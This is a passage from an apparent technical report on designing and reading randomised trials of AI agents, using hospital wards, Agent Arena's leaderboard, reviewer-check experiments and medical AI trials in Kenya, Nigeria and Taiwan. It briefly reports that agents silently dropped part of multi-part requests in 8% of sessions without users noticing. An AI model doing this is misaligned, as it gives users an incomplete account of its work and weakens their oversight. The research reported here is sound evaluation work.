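The bold figures average 8.5% and the others 9.5%, so an agent that has no effect appears to save one patient in a hundred. The analyst has to adjust for time, in effect by comparing wards with and without the agent in the same period. The analyst also has to make an assumption about whether the effect grows as doctors get used to the agent, because wards in group 1 have had it for much longer than those in group 4.

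A parallel trial is the safer default. But if the hospital has already decided to install the agent everywhere, randomising the order in which wards receive it takes almost no extra effort and is far better than letting the most enthusiastic wards go first.

### What the control wards use

The hospital's estimand compares the agent with the wards "working as they do now". Those wards probably use a program that warns about drug interactions, and their doctors may consult a chatbot on their phones. Taking these tools away from the control wards would make the agent look better than it is. Comparing the agent with no AI at all would measure a different effect, and a ban on AI would be hard to enforce. Whichever comparison the hospital chooses, it should record which tools doctors in the control wards actually use.

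A trial could also compare two agents. Zhang distinguishes deciding whether to switch a component on from deciding whether to replace it with another, and notes that most studies of retrieval tools that report gains in task success inform only the second decision. A trial of two agents would also inform only the second, but no doctor would have to work without AI, which would probably reduce refusals. The hospital could also hide which agent is which, so doctors' expectations could not favour either.

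The agent's cost may affect what the control group should receive. Zhang points out that a component's extra computation is part of the treatment if the question is whether to deploy the component, but that a comparison under a fixed budget addresses a different question. If the agent costs as much as ten nurses, the hospital might learn more by giving the control wards the same sum to spend on staff.

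### Versions, records of use and analysis by assignment

Freezing the agent means freezing the model, its instructions, its tools and any guidelines it looks up. The contract should require the vendor to keep that release running until the trial ends. The hospital can log a version number with every suggestion and run the same few dozen test cases each week to catch unannounced changes. If a dangerous fault forces an update, every agent ward should get it on the same day. If a vendor refuses to freeze anything, the trial estimates the effect of a changing service over that particular year.

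The software should also record whether advice appeared, whether a doctor opened it, and whether the doctor then changed an order. These records help to explain a disappointing result. If doctors opened the advice for only 5% of patients, the trial is weak evidence about how good the advice was.

Analysts should count every patient in the group they were assigned to, even if the records show that the doctor never opened the agent's advice. Suppose the agent has no effect and mortality is 10% in both groups. Doctors open its advice for the sickest 40% of patients, of whom 16% die, and ignore it for the rest, of whom 6% die. Comparing only the patients whose doctors opened the advice with the control group would make the agent appear to raise mortality by six percentage points. Comparing the full groups gives 10% in each, which correctly shows no effect. Trialists call this analysis by assignment,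 or intention to treat, and it estimates the effect of providing the agent.

### When an outcome is final

Casheekar and Tangirala define outcome finality as having enough evidence to settle the outcome named by the evaluation, so that no later event can change the label. In their replay, 150 of the writes took effect after a delay. None of the 150 counted as a success when they scored each run as soon as the agent stopped, but all 150 did when they waited for the writes to finish. Cancelling the pending writes and confirming the cancellation also made the outcomes final, but all 150 were then failures.

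They also reviewed the public documents of ten agent evaluations. Eight stated explicitly how they reset the test environment or deliberately kept it, but six did not report what happens to unfinished operations before scoring. Only one person coded the documents, and the evaluations' private procedures may be better than the published ones.

On the wards, the outcome is death within 90 days of admission, so a patient's result is final on day 90, not at discharge. If the hospital reported its results on the last day of a twelve-month trial, about a quarter of the patients would have incomplete follow-up. This would affect both groups about equally in a parallel trial, but in a stepped rollout nearly all of these patients would be on agent wards. The agent would then appear to reduce mortality because some deaths had not happened yet. The hospital should wait 90 days after the last admission,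 and then until the death registry is up to date, before reporting its results.

### How many patients

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%. It wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the fall is real (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of one if the agent has no effect.

With *n* patients in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two death rates is

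SE = √[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / n] = √(0.1719 / n)

The result is significant at the 5% level if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of clearing it, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in all. So 0.01 = 2.80 × SE, and solving for *n* gives

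n = 2.80² × 0.1719 / 0.01² ≈ 13,500 patients per group

The hospital would expect about 1,350 deaths in the control group and 1,215 in the agent group.

Randomising doctors takes more patients, because those who share a doctor tend to have similar results. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between doctors. A value of 0.01 sounds negligible. But the variance of a 10% risk is 0.09, and 1% of that is 0.0009, which corresponds to a standard deviation of three percentage points between doctors' death rates. If each doctor has *m* patients, the variance of the doctor's average is larger than it would be for unrelated patients by a factor of

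1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99

The trial therefore needs 1.99 times as many patients, about 26,800 per group, which means 269 doctors in each group. The same formula applies to larger units. The correlations in this table are illustrative.

| Randomised unit | Patients per unit | ρ | Patients per group | Units per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | – | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Doctor | 100 | 0.01 | 26,800 | 269 |
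| Ward | 200 | 0.01 | 40,300 | 202 |
| Hospital | 20,000 | 0.001 | 283,000 | 15 |

Each extra patient per doctor helps less than the one before. With ρ at 0.01, the trial needs at least 135 doctors in each group even if each doctor treats a million patients.

The formula also shows when randomising patients stops needing fewer patients than randomising doctors. With the 40% spill-over described earlier, a trial that randomises patients has to detect a difference between 9.6% and 9%, which takes about 36,800 patients per group. Randomising doctors would need fewer patients and, if little spills over between doctors, would also measure the full effect. With 20% spill-over, randomising patients takes about 20,900 per group, but the trial would understate the benefit by a fifth.

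Comparing two good agents is even harder. If one reduces mortality to 9% and the other to 8.75%, a trial that randomises patients needs about 203,000 of them in each group.

### Agent Arena

Ordinary users of AI agents produce far more data than any hospital. Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how people use them on its website, runs a randomised trial in its Agent Mode. People use Agent Mode for their own work, mostly coding, research, planning and making documents or images. Arena randomly assigns each new session an orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to call, and users do not learn which one they have. Arena launched its Agent Arena leaderboard, which is based on these sessions, in June 2026 and revised it in November.

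The method can randomise several components of an agent at once, but at launch only the orchestrator varied. The estimand for model *m* is its average result minus the average over a baseline mix, usually every model in equal shares. Arena estimates it by

τ̂(m) = (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over sessions with model m) − (Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, over all sessions)

where Yᵢ is the result of session *i*, and the weight wᵢ is the chosen model's share in the baseline mix divided by its probability of being picked for that session. With several components, the weight is the product of one such ratio for each.

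Suppose Arena sends half of its sessions to model A and a quarter each to B and C, and the models succeed in 60%, 50% and 40% of their sessions. The plain average is 52.5%, because A has more sessions. Weighting each session by an equal share (1/3) divided by its model's actual share gives weights of (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 for A and (1/3)/(1/4) = 4/3 for B and C, and an average of 50%. Relative to that average, A's effect is +10 points, B's is zero and C's is −10. In June, Arena's estimates ranged from +10.7% for GPT 5.5 (High) to −25.1% for Grok 4.3.

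One drawback of this definition is that adding a strong new model lowers every other model's score. If model D joined with 90%, the average would rise to 60% and A's score would fall from +10 to zero, even though A itself had not changed. Arena has anchored its scores to a set of established models since November to prevent this, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

The headline score is an equally weighted average of several signals.

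| Signal in June | What it measured | Change by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs complaint | Whether the user praised the work more often than they complained | None |
| Steerability | Whether a correction by the user led to a fix they accepted | Covers every reply that Arena can judge, so getting it right first time counts |
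| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after one failed through its own mistake | Replaced by Bash Reliability, the rate of failed commands |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | Dropped, because leading models rarely do this |

The changes to Steerability and the bash signal corrected a selection bias that randomisation could not prevent. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the old versions counted only cases where something had already gone wrong. Suppose one model makes 10 mistakes in 100 tasks and fixes 50% of them, while another makes 40 and fixes 80%. The second model scores higher on fixing mistakes but leaves eight unfixed, compared with five for the first. Random routing makes the models' sessions comparable at the start, but not after the analyst keeps only those with mistakes.

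Costs raise a similar problem because users stay longer with some models, and later tasks cost more as the agent has to process more of the earlier conversation. Arena therefore counts the cost of at most the first three tasks in a session. According to Arena's help page, the system may also switch models partway through a session when a response is likely to fail. An analysis by assignment would attribute such a session to the model that began it. Otherwise, a weak model's worst sessions could be attributed to a stronger one.

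Because Arena assigns models at random, differences in these signals between models estimate causal effects for the people who use Agent Mode and the tasks they bring to it. The sample included over 10.9 million sessions by November. But Arena compares models only with each other, so the leaderboard cannot show whether people would do better with no agent.

The signals also cover only the session, so a user may approve a program that crashes a month later. Users miss some faults even during the session. Arena found that agents silently dropped part of a multi-part request 8% of the time. When it began to review whole sessions for a separate index of misconduct, instead of relying on users to object, it caught more failures and most models' failure rates rose. User approval is therefore a surrogate for good work, and it has not been validated for later outcomes. Random routing would support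 a study of those outcomes if Arena collected them, for example by asking users a month later whether the program still worked.

### Randomising checks within a run

A hospital might also want to know which of an agent's actions a person should check. A comparison of checked and unchecked actions in ordinary records would be confounded, because people check what looks wrong. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, instead toss a coin each time the agent proposes to use a tool, to decide whether the proposal goes to a reviewer or goes ahead. They adapt this design from the micro-randomised trial, which health researchers use to test prompts from phone apps.

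One run can contain many reviews, so the effect of a review depends on what happens later. For a proposal with history *h* (everything recorded up to that point), they define the effect as

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h]

where Y(1; π) is the final result if the reviewer checks this proposal, Y(0; π) is the result if not, and π is the rule for all later reviews. Averaging this over a group of proposals, such as all order cancellations, gives the first two of their three estimands:

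- **Effect with randomised continuation:** the effect of reviewing this proposal when a coin still decides each later review.
- **Effect with no later review:** the effect of reviewing this proposal when the reviewer checks nothing afterwards.
- **Policy gain:** the average result of reviewing every proposal in the group throughout the run, minus the average result of never reviewing anything.

Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 20% of its runs, and a review at either of two points would catch it. With no reviews, 80% of runs succeed. Adding only the first review raises success to 100%, a gain of 20 percentage points. If a coin flip decides whether the second review happens, 90% of runs succeed without the first review, so adding the first review gains only 10 points. Using both reviews gains 20 points over using neither, not 40, because either review alone catches every mistake.

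Randomisation alone is enough to estimate the effect with randomised continuation, but not the other two estimands, because few runs happen to follow the rules that define them. If ten proposals remain, only about one run in a thousand will have no further reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fit a model of how the effect of a review varies with the run's history, and these estimates can be wrong if the model is wrong.

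They tested the design on two small agents, built on GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, with the stronger GPT-6 Luna as reviewer. Each agent did ten runs on each of 228 tasks in tau-bench Retail, where it handles orders for simulated customers, for a total of 2,280 runs per agent. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing both look-ups and changes to records improved task success. The intervals for the effect lay above zero for cancelling orders and changing items, but included zero for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups had almost no effect on average, though reviewing look-ups of account details helped.

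Sawarni and colleagues also checked the model-based estimates in the retail experiment. They tested nine policies, each of which reviews one type of proposal, by running each policy 456 times with GPT-5 nano. All nine did better than never reviewing, both in the direct runs and in the model's estimates. The two intervals overlapped for every policy, and the direct estimate fell inside the model's interval for eight of the nine. The direct check took 4,104 new runs, while the model reused the original 2,280. This is good evidence that the model worked on these tasks, though it could still fail on others.

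In ToolSandbox, agents operate a simulated phone, and a score measures how closely their actions meet each task's requirements. Each agent did 3,096 runs, with 33 tools sorted into 49 overlapping groups. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing proposals about time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing one tool, which turns a date into a timestamp, raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A developer who can run only a limited number of checks might start with that tool.

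However, the timestamp result needs a separate test, because with 49 groups, two or three intervals would exclude zero by chance even if reviews never helped. The intervals are not adjusted for the number of groups. Sawarni and colleagues recommend new trials of the most promising tools, with the comparisons chosen in advance.

The outcomes here are still benchmark scores, but the same design would work on hospital wards. The hospital could randomise whether a pharmacist checks each dose the agent suggests. Dosing errors would be a better outcome to measure than deaths, because one check might lower a patient's risk of death by at most 0.1 percentage points, and detecting that would take over a million patients in each group.

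### Problems that remain after randomisation

Losing track of even a few patients can matter when the effect is small. Suppose the hospital cannot trace 1% of the patients in each group. If it counts them all as alive, mortality is 9% with the agent and 10% without. If the untraced patients had all died in the agent group and all survived in the control group, the rates would be equal. In the reverse case, the agent would have lowered mortality by two points. The truth is probably nearer the middle, but only follow-up can establish that, so the hospital may learn more by spending money on tracing patients than on recruiting them. Wards that stop using the agent should stay in the analysis, and the hospital should keep recording their deaths.

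Some interference will also remain whichever unit is randomised. A trial across many hospitals can measure it by giving the agent to a random 20% of wards in some hospitals and 80% in others. If control wards do better in the 80% hospitals, the agent's benefit is spreading to them. If they do worse, the wards with the agent may be taking scanners or staff time from them.

Hospitals that volunteer for a trial are likely to have better computers and keener doctors than the rest. Randomising wards within them gives an unbiased estimate of the agent's effect, but only for those hospitals. Organisers can invite a random sample of hospitals, though many will decline. They can also report the effect separately for well-staffed and short-staffed wards, so that a buyer can weight the results to match its own mix of wards.

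Finally, the agent may be out of date before the results arrive. None of the 18 entries on Agent Arena's first leaderboard in June 2026 was among the top 15 in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) on 22 November. A trial that randomises doctors needs about 53,700 patients in total. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would take nearly three years to admit that many. Ten such hospitals could admit them in a little over three months and have final outcomes three months later. If the vendor releases a new version partway, the organisers can add it as a third group. They should compare it only with control patients admitted during the same months, because earlier patients may have faced a different flu season or different staffing.

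## What trials of deployed AI have found

Few trials of medical AI have measured whether patients live or die. Topol's *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024) found that none of the 88 randomised trials published by then had mortality as its main outcome. Most measured intermediate results, such as whether doctors found a polyp. Most trials that have since counted deaths tested simple alerts, which make one prediction or apply one rule. The fullest evidence on a language-model agent comes from a chain of clinics in Kenya, where researchers studied the same tool first by grading clinicians' notes and then by following up patients.

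### AI Consult and the errors in clinicians' notes

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult is an agent in a limited sense. Each time a clinical officer finishes part of a patient's record, GPT-4o reviews the record so far and returns a signal: green for no concerns, yellow for advice the officer can open, or red for a warning the officer must acknowledge. The officer makes every decision.

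Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. In an internal audit, the closest thing the tool had to a benchmark score, Penda's quality team rated 100 cases, gave 85 of the outputs a 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none unsafe. But clinicians had to click a button to get its advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs automatically.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the second version across 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave access to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, so clinicians did not choose whether they had access, although the researchers called their work a quality improvement study.

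A panel of 108 physicians then used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main study period, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Korom and colleagues report that the tool would prevent one treatment error in every 13.9 visits. These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

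However, the ratings are a weak guide to the quality of care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would not by itself favour either group, but the physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A sensible treatment may look like an error if the note does not explain it, so some of the improvement could come from fuller notes rather than better care.

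Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% responded. Of those treated with AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients were less likely to seek help elsewhere if a physician judged that Penda had given them inappropriate medicine (7.9% compared with 12.3%), so this behaviour was also a poor measure of the quality of care.

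### The same tool and patients' recovery

A second trial of AI Consult began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which patients' clinicians had the tool, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the events.

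| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of visits | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Assignment | Random, by clinician within each clinic | Random, by clinician |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Encouragement to use it | From March: coaching, peer champions, and feedback on how each clinician ranked | No added incentives |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
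| Result with and without the tool | Treatment errors: about 49% and 57% | Treatment failure: 2.2% and 2.0% |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Both studies assigned the tool at random, so confounding does not explain the different results. The studies measured different outcomes, and Penda's effort to get clinicians to act on the advice also differed. That effort seems to have mattered in 2025. During the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, and the interval included zero.

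Agweyu and colleagues do not report whether the clinicians in their trial had used AI Consult before, but many of them almost certainly had. Penda employs only a little over 100 clinical officers, and the earlier study included 106 clinicians and the trial 103. If clinicians were assigned to groups in the trial without regard to their earlier group, about half of the control group had just spent up to 11 weeks with the tool.

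Control clinicians may have kept some of what they learned from AI Consult. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without. If AI Consult lowers treatment failures by 16%, and half of the control clinicians retain half of that benefit, failures in the control group would already be 4% lower and the trial would measure a fall of 12.5%. Clinicians could also learn from colleagues in the other group. One user in the 2025 study described "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

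### Which benefits the trial rules out

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not, so the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. But after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08).

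The direction probably changed because the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can hide a benefit:

| | Failure without tool | Failure with tool | Share of control patients | Share of tool patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
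| Clinic 1 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 50% | 15% |
| Clinic 2 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 50% | 85% |
| Both clinics | | | 2.0% fail | 2.2% fail |

The tool prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic, but failures look more common with it overall because more of its patients attend the clinic with the higher failure rate. Randomising clinicians within each clinic, as Penda did in 2025, would have made such an imbalance less likely. The adjustment was part of the trial's main analysis, so there is no need to suspect that the researchers chose it to get a better result. Still, a result deserves less confidence if adjustment changes its direction.

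Treatment failures were rare, so the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the two risks. The interval therefore makes a fall of more than about 45% or a rise of more than about 8% unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A halving now looks unlikely, although a second analysis, which also let the tool's effect vary between clinics, gave an interval from 0.50 to 1.12, which just includes a halving. The data are compatible with a 13% or 16% fall in treatment failures, matching the fall in errors, and also with no effect, so the trial did not refute the earlier study.

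A trial able to detect a 16% fall, from 2.0% to 1.68%, would need about 27,700 patients per group even if all clinicians were alike. Agweyu and colleagues assumed that differences between clinicians would raise that number by half, which makes it about 41,500. Their trial had about 4,700. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, estimates in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people in total.

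Even that might not be enough, because preventing 13% of errors may not prevent 13% of failures. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed in only about 2%, so most errors evidently do no harm that shows within 14 days. Some failures also happen after care without errors. If errors cause half of the failures, preventing 13% of errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to 1.87%. Detecting that difference would take about 176,000 patients per group, before any allowance for clinicians.

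The 14-day limit could also hide a benefit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow signal about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect that she says she would have missed. If she had missed it and the baby had recovered from his cold within two weeks, a trial like this one would probably have counted the visit as a success.

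Missing data also matter because there were so few failures. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the control group. They also excluded 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups and 570 whose clinicians had not agreed to take part. Only six patients died, so the trial provides almost no information about mortality. Fourteen patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital, and the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94.

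The trial confirmed that AI Consult improves notes. Among 2,000 visits the physician panel reviewed, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the note. But the researchers found no clear improvement when they checked particular practices, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these checks involved few patients, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

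### Reviewers who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes mean better care by asking doctors who had examined the same patients. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each health worker saw a patient, drafted a care plan, received a language model's comments on it, and wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated both plans in random order without being told which was which. The tool gave one round of comments per patient, so it was less interactive, and less like an agent, than AI Consult.

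The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They reported that the advice improved care in 95% of visits, but like the developers in METR's first trial, they may have overestimated how much AI helped them. The doctors who had met the patients found an error in 64.2% of the original plans, and this share was only 0.9 percentage points lower after the advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Omissions of needed medicines became less common by 2.5 points, while unhelpful tests became more common.

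Abaluck and colleagues also sent the plans for 59 patients to academic physicians, who worked only from written records. The two kinds of reviewer reached different conclusions about the same plans:

| Reviewers of the same 59 patients | Change in share of plans with an error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from records | −15.8 points | −24 to −7 |
| Doctors who had examined the patients | −3.6 points | −13 to +6 |

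The researchers picked cases in which the on-site doctor had found serious harm or a large change between the two plans, so the sample was not random. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and it is unclear which reviewers were right. The academic physicians may have known more about the long-term risks, or the on-site doctors may have had good reason to doubt that a patient would keep to a stricter treatment. Still, the disagreement is a reason for caution about the 2025 Penda study, whose physicians also worked only from notes.

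Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. The advice led health workers to order anaemia tests for 14.5% of patients instead of 9.1%. Yet the share of patients who had anaemia but for whom they ordered no test barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.8%. Nearly all the extra tests went to patients without anaemia. The advice did reduce unnecessary malaria tests. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

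Abaluck and colleagues could compare a health worker's plans for the same patient before and after receiving advice, so they did not randomise who received it. However, the health worker might have improved the second plan simply by thinking again. If so, the advice helped even less than the small improvement suggests. For ethical reasons, neither plan affected the patient's treatment, so the study cannot show whether the advice changes anyone's health.

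### An alert that lowered mortality

The best evidence that deployed AI has saved lives comes from a much simpler tool. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a neural network that reads an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of death. The system warned the doctor if the risk was higher than that of 95% of people in earlier research, but it did not hold conversations or suggest treatment. About a tenth of the hospital patients crossed this threshold.

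The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients in Taiwan, and randomized patients individually. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The death rate was about 17% lower with the alert (hazard ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.99). Among high-risk patients, it was 31% lower (hazard ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.90).

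The alert probably worked by drawing doctors' attention to patients who were sicker than they seemed. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and far fewer of them died of heart disease (0.2% against 2.4%). Lin and colleagues caution that they have not fully worked out how the alert lowered mortality. The fall in heart deaths also looks too large to take at face value. If each group had about 800 high-risk patients, those percentages represent roughly two deaths against 19.

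The overall benefit may also be smaller than it appears. With about 8,000 patients per group, a trial has about a 62% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%. Trials of that size tend to reach statistical significance when chance has exaggerated the effect. Several of the researchers could also profit from use of the tool outside Taiwan's military hospitals. An independent replication would be valuable, especially since such results are rare. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, includes no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its main outcome.

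Other electrocardiogram alerts have changed care without a demonstrated effect on survival. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an alert for weakly pumping hearts in 13,631 patients at a Taiwanese hospital. In earlier validation, the tool had caught 72.4% of such cases and correctly cleared 89.1% of other patients. In the trial, doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients with the alert and 1.1% without it. Death rates within 30 days were almost equal, at 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, interval 0.84 to 1.17).

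A large effect on deaths was hardly possible, because the extra diagnoses amounted to about 27 patients in a group of 6,840, of whom nearly 300 died. Even if earlier diagnosis had saved a third of those 27 within the month, nine fewer deaths would have been too few to distinguish from chance. An alert for a certain type of heart attack had a more immediate effect. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2025 review, it shortened the median time from arrival to reopening the blocked artery, a surrogate for survival, from 96 minutes to 82 in a trial of 43,234 patients.

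### Kidney alerts and a possible harm

Hospitals often fail to record acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, even though it is associated with a much higher risk of death, so many have installed alerts for it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested one at six American hospitals. The alert used the standard clinical definition, a set rise in creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood), rather than machine learning, and displayed a pop-up when a doctor opened the patient's record.

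The researchers randomly assigned 6,030 patients to have a visible alert or a silent one. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the visible alert and 20.9% of the others had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Mortality was 8.9% in both groups. Doctors responded only slightly to the visible alert. For example, they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with it and 34.8% of those without it.

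The equal death rates conceal a difference between hospitals:

| Hospitals | Deaths with alert | Deaths without | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 | 232 | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

If the alert caused the difference in the second row, about seven in every hundred patients who had the alert at those two hospitals died because of it. Some evidence supports this. Two years before the trial, mortality among similar patients there was 8.6%, the same as in the control group, so the control group's mortality was not unusually low. Adjusting for patients' condition at the start lowered the relative risk of death to 1.58 but did not eliminate the increase.

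There are also good reasons to doubt this result. Wilson and colleagues' planned comparison of the six hospitals gave a borderline result (P = 0.05), and they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and the researchers could compare any of several outcomes, so a striking difference in one of these comparisons is less surprising than it looks. They also found no mechanism, as extra fluids, drug exposure and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. Wilson and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis and warn against blaming the hospitals' non-teaching status. Hospitals installing a similar alert should at least count deaths at each site.

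Later research gives little reason to expect such alerts to save lives. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined an alert with recommended treatments in a trial of 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injury, but patients did no better. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in mortality, though kidney injury was less likely to get worse.

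### Accuracy, decisions and outcomes compared

| Tool | Evidence of performance | Effect on decisions | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult (language-model agent) | 85 of 100 outputs of version 1 scored 4 or 5 out of 5 | 13% fewer treatment errors, judged from notes | Treatment failure: odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Advice to Nigerian health workers (language model, one round of comments) | Similar models did about as well as general physicians on written cases | 54% of prescriptions changed, with little improvement according to on-site doctors | Not measured |
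| Mortality-risk alert (neural network) | Patients it flagged were much more likely to die | More intensive care for high-risk patients | Deaths in 90 days: 3.6% against 4.3% |
| Weak-heart alert (neural network) | Caught 72.4% of cases and cleared 89.1% of other patients | New diagnoses: 1.5% against 1.1% | Deaths in 30 days: 4.3% against 4.5%, no clear difference |
| Kidney-injury alert (fixed rule) | Correct for all but 11 of 6,030 patients | Fluids by drip: 38.4% against 34.8% | Deaths in 14 days: 8.9% in both groups |

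The kidney alert was almost never wrong, and laboratory errors caused the 11 exceptions. It was the most accurate tool in the table but did not lower mortality, so accuracy alone does not guarantee a benefit. The tools cover different illnesses and periods, so the table cannot show how strongly accuracy predicts benefit in general.

What doctors could do with the information may matter more. The mortality-risk alert gave doctors information they could not easily see for themselves about a small group of patients, and they could respond with closer monitoring and intensive care. The kidney alert repeated a blood result already in the record, for a condition with few proven treatments. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but before choosing an agent, a hospital can ask which patients the agent would give doctors new information about and what the doctors would do differently.

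None of these trials shows that a language-model agent prevents deaths. Poor advice does not seem to have been the main obstacle at Penda, though a newer model than GPT-4o would probably give better advice. In the 2026 trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of those cases, and the panel thought their decisions about whether to follow it were justified in 28%. Penda's coaching in 2025 had roughly halved the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, from 35–40% to 20%. A trial that randomised the coaching as well as the tool could show whether getting clinicians to act on the advice helps patients.

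## Estimating the effect when the agent cannot be randomised

Sometimes a hospital cannot run a randomised trial. The agent may already be on every ward, doctors may refuse to work without it, or the vendor may have only old records. An analyst can still estimate the agent's effect, but has to replace random assignment with an assumption about how patients or wards came to have the agent.

### Judging a sepsis policy from old records

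AI Clinician gives advice on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, in which an infection damages the organs. Komorowski and colleagues studied it in 2018 using only past records, so no patient received its advice. They had to estimate how patients would have fared under the system's policy (its rule for choosing a treatment). Researchers call this off-policy evaluation.

The records divide each patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, the patient is in one of 750 states, and the doctors choose one of 25 dose combinations. An algorithm worked out which choices led to the best survival, scoring +100 for each patient who lived and −100 for each who died.

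Importance weighting then gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. A patient's weight is

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

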